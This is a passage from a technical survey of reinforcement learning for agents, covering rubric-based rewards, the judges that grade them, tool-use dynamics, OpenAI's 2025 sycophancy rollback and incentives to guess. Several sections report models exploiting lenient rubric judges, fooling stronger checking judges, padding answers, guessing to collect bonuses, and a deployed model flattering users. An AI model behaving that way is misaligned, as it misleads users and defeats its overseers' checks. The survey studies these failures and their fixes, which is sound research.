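Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, distinguish local interference from a real trade-off, which they call a seesaw. Local interference means that the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart at a particular update. A seesaw means that one ability gets worse during training as the other gets better. Local interference may cause a seesaw but doesn't prove that there is one.

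They trained a 4B Qwen3 model to use services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to agents. The angle hovered around 90 degrees, with occasional excursions beyond it. They saw intermittent interference, with no sustained period in which one ability had to decline. Their remedy applies only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees, and removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

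$$\tilde{g}_R = g_R - \frac{g_R \cdot g_T}{|g_T|^2}\, g_T$$

The researchers treated the tool gradient the same way and gave reasoning and tool calls separate rewards. The trained agent completed 25 of 95 tasks, compared with 15 before training and 21 without the gradient correction. These are single runs, so the four-task difference could easily be chance. The reasoning reward is also weak, because it measures keywords shared with the task and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and a wrong argument can score well on both.

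So far nobody has shown a lasting trade-off in reinforcement learning between using tools and reasoning without them. The clearest loss, TRICE's fall to 34.1%, came from imitation training and shrank when the examples covered work both with and without tools.

### Optional tools that stay unused

Reinforcement learning can fail to encourage tool use even without a conflict. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, with the option of using Python, web search or a zoom tool. The models first imitated example solutions, about 25% of which contained a tool call. During later training with GRPO, the share of rollouts with a tool call stayed between 20% and 35%.

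One cause is how GRPO compares attempts. If three of eight attempts use a tool and all fail, while four of the other five succeed, every tool call gets an advantage of −1, even if one of them was nearly right. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every attempt that used one failed, compared with 25% for attempts without tools. Some of that gap comes from the number of attempts, because at the same success rate two attempts are more likely than six to all fail.

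Adding a reward bonus for tool calls lowered average accuracy on four tests from 51.9% to 50.8%. Kang and colleagues raised it to 53.9% by keeping the reasoning before a failed call and sampling new calls from that point. Doubling the number of ordinary rollouts raised it only to 52.4%.

Low use isn't always a fault, though. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derived how tool use on a single question should change when only the answer earns a reward. Let $I$ be the share of rollouts that use a tool, $C$ their accuracy and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. In an idealised model of training,

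$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool use grows only while answers that use the tool are right more often than direct answers. If 30% of rollouts use the tool and are right 40% of the time, against 60% for the others, the rate of change in tool use is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.042, so it shrinks. Training responds to how well the model uses the tool now, so the model may stop using a tool that it could have learned to use well.

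Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7B image-and-text model on demonstrations with different numbers of calls, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. The results are in per cent:

| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Questions on which it used a tool | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| 2–3 | 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| 4 or more | 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

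The first copy used tools on three-quarters of the questions and gained nothing from them. The last copy hardly used tools, yet did worse when they were available, much as the untrained Qwen3 models had on BeyondAIME. How often an agent calls a tool is therefore a poor measure of whether the tool helps. The demonstrations with many calls contained little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the single-call set. When the team kept only those with the most reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the material, final accuracy rose on all five tests.

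Training with tools may help an agent even after it stops using them. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that gradually stopped using its tools during training still scored 1.1 points higher than one that had never been allowed any, though a gap this small may not be reliable.

### Waiting for tools

When a rollout uses tools, the model often has to wait for their results. Du and colleagues report that a run of 512 updates took about 36 hours on eight GPUs, and that tool calls took up roughly 70% of that time, or about 25 hours. Each update used 256 rollouts with up to 20 calls each, so one update could involve more than 5,000 calls.

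Code also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. TRICE's sandbox has to keep each rollout's variables until the rollout ends, which may be 128 calls later. Live services change over time, may expose private data and can have real side effects. Du and colleagues used vetted services and capped the number of calls. They relied on single runs because repeating them is expensive, and they list this as a limitation.

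To keep training stable, TRICE had to make only one update from each batch of rollouts, a quarter as many as in the setting that collapsed. Its reinforcement learning ran on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, compared with eight for the imitation stage. TRICE's responses with Python were shorter than text-only ones, which offsets some of the training compute when the model is in use.

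## Research plans and reports graded against written criteria

A plan for an experiment or a report on medical evidence has no single right version, so a short program can't grade it as it could the mathematics problems used in ReTool and TRICE. Since 2025 many developers have given a model judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the particular question, and rewarded the agent for the criteria its output meets. Asking the judge for an overall mark out of ten would leave the choice of criteria to the judge, and judges tend to favour long answers.

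### Adding up the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion a weight and computed the reward as

$$r(x, o) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, o)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the output $o$ meets it and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a reference, this becomes the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

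One of their questions describes a patient with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The table shows four of its criteria, with the weights the team used for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria, and two invented answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full deficit correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
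| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the blood results show severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |

Both answers score 2.0/3.0 ≈ 0.67, although only answer A gives the dose that the question asked for.

OpenAI language models used reference answers to write the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a formula combined the results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. Compared with training using a judge that had no rubric, the best version improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test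 of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA.

Another experiment separates the rubric's contribution from that of the reference answer. Here the team trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
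| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric written without one, and using the reference to write the rubric worked best. The weights mattered little. In a related test, the score was 37.2% with the importance labels and 38.8% without them. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of these gains may come from fitting that model's grading rather than from better answers. The smaller gain on GPQA doesn't have this problem, because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

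### Research plans with criteria from published papers

A published paper records a problem, its constraints and a solution that reviewers accepted. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used such papers to build training data without asking experts to write any. A model read each paper and extracted research goals, each with a list of criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. Another model picked the best goal from each paper and cut that goal's list to ten criteria. The machine-learning set had 6,872 goals.

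One goal was to improve the instructions that come with software tools so that language models can use them. Some of its criteria repeated the goal's requirements, such as full automation. Others covered points the goal left out, such as a rule for when to stop revising the instructions.

The agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, wrote its plan without tools and without seeing the criteria. It could reason at any length before writing the plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the criteria and reference solution in its prompt. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran past 750 words or lacked the required markers. A plan that met seven of the ten criteria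 earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They found its plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements. However, they favoured the trained model in only 44% of comparisons on how clearly the plan could be followed, and in only 36% on feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured expert opinion and not research results.

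The frozen grader's marks did not reflect the plans' growing complexity. Its marks for cost and effort improved during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the reward, got worse. After about 120 updates, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and later plans contained superfluous detail that may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the trained model from update 100.

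A 4-billion-parameter model met 12.0% of criteria before training, 3.4% after imitating the reference solutions and 29.7% after reinforcement learning with the 30-billion-parameter grader. After imitation, the model copied the style of the solutions, down to their opening word, but no longer followed requirements stated in the goal.

### Training the planner apart from the writer

For an agent with tools, a plan can be the sequence of tool calls itself. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained one model to search and run code, and left the final answer to a second, untrained model. Their judge never graded that answer. It decided whether the planner had made all the calls that the question needed, and the reward averaged $N$ such verdicts:

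$$R_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i(\tau)$$

where $\gamma_i(\tau)$ is 1 if verdict $i$ finds the rollout $\tau$ complete and 0 if not. The team subtracted penalties for repeated and faulty calls, and gave −1 for a badly formatted rollout.

The argument for rewarding completeness is that a judge can spot a missing step, such as an exchange rate the agent never looked up, more easily than it can tell whether the final answer is right. On 925 rollouts labelled by people, completeness verdicts matched the labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for verdicts on the answers.

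On Chinese factual questions with known answers, an 8-billion-parameter planner led to correct answers 51.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a single model trained on judgements of its answers. This result is more convincing than the planner's 10-to-13-point lead in completeness, because the planner was trained on completeness. But the two systems differed in both the reward and the division of work, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

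### DR Tulu's changing rubrics

A rubric that a model writes from memory may miss what a good report on a recent subject should contain. *Deep research* agents search many sources and write long reports with citations, so their graders need up-to-date facts too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open deep research agent and used its search results to improve the rubrics.

Qwen3-8B was first trained to imitate about 16,000 rollouts, mostly written by GPT-5, and then trained with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. During each rollout it could search the web, open pages and search scientific papers. For most questions, GPT-4.1 wrote the starting rubric after reading the results of a web search. About 56% of the criteria in these rubrics required something specific, such as a named benchmark, compared with 22% of criteria written without a search.

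The rubric then changed during training. After the agent wrote a group of reports on a question, GPT-4.1 read them along with their search results and proposed criteria that separated the better reports from the worse ones. For example, when some reports in a small experiment unexpectedly contained Python code, GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code. GPT-4.1-mini scored each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.

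To keep the list short, the team removed any added criterion on which every report scored the same and kept those whose scores varied most. Under GRPO, a criterion that every report meets doesn't affect the update. But scores also vary when the judge applies a criterion inconsistently, so this rule can keep noisy criteria as well as useful ones.

For part of the training, the agent also earned a reward for its citations:

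$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited sources that exist among the agent's search results. $\overline{F_1}$ is the average score of the report's claims. For each claim, a judge rates how well the cited passages support it (0, 0.5 or 1) and whether they are relevant (0 or 1). The F1 formula combines the two ratings into the claim's score. A claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0.

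Suppose a report makes four claims. Its sources fully support two and partly support one, and the fourth lacks a needed citation. The claims score 1, 1, 0.67 and 0, for an average of 0.67. If all the cited sources exist, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.80. A report full of real but irrelevant citations would still earn 0.4. As with the human comparisons behind WebGPT, a claim can earn full marks even when its source is wrong. Turning the citation reward off partway through training made little difference to the test scores, so most of the gains probably came from the rubrics.

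Shao and colleagues tested the agent on four sets of questions that require long answers. ScholarQA covers scientific literature and also grades citations.

| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
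| Search-R1, 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Search-R1's score shows that training on short answers prepares an agent poorly for writing reports. Much of DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi's larger model comes from ScholarQA, where Tongyi lost marks for giving no citations. On the other three sets the lead averages 6.8 points, and DR Tulu trails OpenAI's system by 2. DR Tulu costs about $0.002 per question to run on ScholarQA, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's system, though its final reinforcement learning run took 27,000 GPU hours.

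Imitating GPT-5 accounts for 22 points of DR Tulu's improvement over Qwen3-8B, and reinforcement learning for about 12. The changing rubrics added at most 2 points over the starting rubrics alone. The method doesn't need a stronger judge. When Qwen3-8B both wrote the rubrics and graded the reports, the average score after 1,000 updates was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models.

### Same rubric, different judge

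Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of judge matters more than this. In *Judging the Judges*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base five times on the same rubrics, each time with a different judge. The trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, compared with 25.7% before training, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst.

How well model judges agree with people depends on what they have to decide. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judge and two of the researchers agreed on 89.3% of 664 verdicts about single criteria. In *QUBRIC* (2026), agreement ranged from 75% to 86% across several judges, on a sample of 100. On comparisons of whole research plans, the majority verdict of three leading models agreed only weakly with Goel and colleagues' experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (where 0 is chance agreement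 and 1 is perfect).

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics for clarity increased agreement among model judges but not their agreement with people.

Averaging two judges didn't help Liu and colleagues either. The resulting model scored 30.7%, between the models trained with each judge alone. Ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better. They replaced the reward for each of these answers with the average of the rest of the group, which made its advantage zero. This raised the score to 34.7%, and their best combination of methods reached 36.4%. On GPQA, the best combination beat the best single judge by only 0.6 points, less than one question on the half of the test they used.

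### Gains that another judge rejects

An agent in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model's. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

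With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini had accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or counted a mention of the topic as the specific fact required. The agent's HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

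A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. With the rubrics, the panel of models preferred the agent trained with the stronger judge to the untrained agent on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained agent on 78.4%. The trained agent's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

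A second judge that takes no part in training can at least show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 updates with both the training judge and a stronger one from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the agent is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, describes a study in which agents trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used to check them.

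### Points for mentioning things

The two answers about sodium bicarbonate scored the same because a weighted sum lets minor points make up for a missing dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters in medical advice. Rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on separate physician-agreed criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

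The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Grouping the first two bicarbonate criteria together and the last two together would give answer A 0.67 and answer B 0.33. But putting the first three criteria in one group would reverse the ranking, giving answer A 0 and answer B 0.10. ProRubric also cancels a group's credit if the answer does something specified for that group, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised the physicians'-criteria score from 26.0% to 36.8% with no loss on HealthBench, but the score remained far below the untrained model's 54.1%.

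Length alone doesn't explain the harm, because shortening the trained model's answers by 42% left their score on the physicians' criteria about the same. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that six judges gave similar marks to one model's answers of about 230 characters and another's of about 520. Among answers to the same question, longer ones did score higher, apparently because they covered more criteria. That study graded finished answers, but an agent in training can learn to write more to cover more criteria. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 97% of answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training.

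Developers can prevent answers from growing longer during training. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty more than halved the length of its answers without lowering its score. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364, though its developers warn that short answers can still exploit a judge.

### Rubrics for single steps

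Rubrics can also help with credit assignment in long tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, found that 96.5% of a small model's early rollouts failed, and that 85.6% of groups contained no success for GRPO to learn from. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts did something useful. TRCA (transition-wise rubric credit assignment) rewards a step for finding relevant evidence or completing part of the task, and penalises invalid actions. A language model writes the criteria before training, and the team checks them against what the environment returns, so training doesn't require a model judge.

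The reward for step $t$ combines two scores:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{F} + \lambda\, r_t^{B}$$

$r_t^{F}$ counts every criterion the step meets, $r_t^{B}$ counts only criteria that no earlier step has met, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two, so finding the same fact twice earns less the second time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA beat the other methods tested on WebShop by 6.0% to 12.6%. Its step rewards depend on what the environment returns, so they are closer to tool-execution signals than to judgements of a final output.

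*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge for each step, but limits how far good points can make up for bad ones. A step that makes progress normally earns a credit of +0.5, but if it also breaks a core requirement of the task, its credit can't exceed −0.9. Adding these credits to GRPO's usual advantage raised average scores on three sets of agent tasks by 4.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter model.

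## High scores for flattery and guessing

Agents learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini as a rubric judge in experiments, where a panel of stronger models could catch the errors. In April 2025 a similar failure reached ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' ratings, and the new version flattered users.

### Thumbs up for agreement

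OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

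OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model uses memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

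OpenAI did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

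The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one once $w$ passes 3/7, or about 0.43. Raising $w$ from 0.30 to 0.40 leaves the frank reply ahead, but a second increase of the same size, to 0.50, makes training favour the flattering reply.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records the user's reaction at the time, so it can't reflect later outcomes, such as a business failing a year after the reply.

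### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. But this comparison relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

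The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name flattery as the problem. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI released the model on the strength of good test results, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

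After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and revise how it uses feedback in training, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and users who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied for a long time.

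OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company reached it within a week of the event. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same, so how much user ratings contributed is unknown. Olmo 3's developers did not use such ratings for the preference pairs that more than doubled their model's sycophantic agreement. Training can therefore make a model sycophantic without user ratings, and removing the thumbs signal might not have been enough to prevent the problem at OpenAI.

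### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Rewarding correct answers avoids the problem of flattery, since a program can check them by comparing two strings, but it can encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

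Suppose the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward for answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

"I don't know" earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is above zero. This is true even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is about 1 in 365. ReTool gives −1 for anything but a correct answer, including "I don't know", so answering is still better.

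The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than no answer. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points and "I don't know" still earns 0, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, set the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. For 75% the penalty is 3. (Kalai and colleagues' paper lists it as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

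The effect on training is easy to see in a group of eight attempts. Suppose the model says "I don't know" three times and guesses five times, and one guess is right. These are the GRPO advantages with no penalty and with a penalty of 3:

| Attempt | Number | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +2.65 | +1.44 |
| Wrong guess | 4 | −0.38 | −0.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.38 | +0.83 |

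Without the penalty, training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong guess. With the penalty, the lucky guess still scores highest, but the five guesses have a total advantage of about −2.5, while the three "I don't know" answers have a total of about +2.5.

An agent with a search engine still does best by guessing when a search fails to settle the question, if it is rewarded only for right answers. Under some search rewards, such as F1 with a 0.1 minimum, a completely wrong answer even scores higher than no answer.

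Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on tests of finished models, which developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They want existing tests to state a confidence threshold in the question and penalise wrong answers accordingly, because adding another specialised test for made-up facts would leave the main incentive to guess in place. Stating the threshold also makes the comparison fair, because models that would otherwise suit different thresholds, such as 50% and 90%, can adjust to it.

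A model trained with such a penalty in its reward could learn to decline every question before it has learned to answer any. If it is right 10% of the time and the penalty is 3, it loses 2.6 points on average for each answer, whereas declining earns 0. Once it declined every question, all the attempts in a group would earn 0, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from.

### Paying for honest confidence

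Another way to discourage bluffing is to ask for a confidence along with the answer, and to score both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, discusses how sure it is and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

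$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The second term is the squared error of the stated confidence, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950 under the name *Brier score*. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
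| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

Reporting the honest figure, 0.3, gives the highest expected score, 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment reward used the plain difference between two scores and did not have this property.

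Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the squared-error term, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues point out this weakness in earlier methods that trained on calibration alone. Adding the reward for correctness doesn't fix this for every measure of confidence. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure, an answer given with an honest confidence of 30% has an expected reward of about −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would still be better.

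The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the team had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. A perfect score is 0.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets (%) | Calibration error on six other sets |
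|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and removed nearly all the calibration error. Without it (second row), the model was right 63% of the time but claimed to be certain every time, which gives a calibration error of 0.37. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

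A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. A model that is right 62% of the time could get a perfect 0 by stating 62% for every answer. A better check is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. RLCR scored 69% on this check on HotpotQA. Its confidences help, but a user who relied on them would still often trust the wrong answer.

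Results on mathematics were similar. RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the ordinary reward. But a separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right had the same calibration error as RLCR, and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did slightly better than this separate model on unfamiliar subjects, but its main advantage is that it doesn't need a second large model at every use.

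Prompting the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that discussion reached 0.09, using less than half as many tokens as the full version, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the average error was still large at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

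RLCR teaches a model to give its best guess and state how confident it is, rather than to say "I don't know". The user or another program then has to decide which answers to ignore.

### How often leading models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures guessing separately from knowledge. They work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A new version in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives its size as 3,000. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

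$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

It is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined to answer.

The rate varies widely between leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort as the lowest, both at 4%.

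A model can have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to a model called LFM3-1.7B. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so it guessed on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't know.

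The rate can also mislead when a model improves. A model that answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 120 wrong and declines 90 has a rate of 57%. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 60%, although it guesses no more than before.

Developers can reduce guessing without giving up knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that guessing fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from the older version of the test, so they don't show that guessing rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies don't disclose enough about their training to trace any of these differences to the design of a reward, such as one that penalises wrong answers. Other parts of training, standing instructions and the effort setting could all matter.

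The tests are changing in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to a low hallucination rate, so developers who want a high ranking have some reason to discourage guessing.

### When a search agent stops improving its searches

Guessing can also undermine the training of agents that are supposed to look things up. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, describes a search agent that earned a small bonus for putting its answer in the required box. The agent learned to collect it by guessing without searching. The developers removed the bonus and now give a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. Two pointless calls would satisfy that rule, but the answer must still earn credit from a model judge.

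*QAgent* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found a subtler problem in a Search-R1 training run. At first the agent got better at both finding evidence and using it. Later it earned more reward mainly by making better use of what it found, while its searching improved less. QAgent's own agent, like s3's searcher, only has to find documents for another model to read.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the agent's job. Search-R1 answers questions itself, so better reading is a real improvement. QAgent's answer is discarded, so the same improvement raises its score without making it more useful.

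The team's cure was to change whose answer the judge grades. In the first stage, QAgent learns from its own answers, as Search-R1 does. In the second, a frozen model answers from the documents that QAgent found, and the reward is

$$R = \text{EM}(\text{frozen model's answer}) + 0.5 \times \text{Hit}$$

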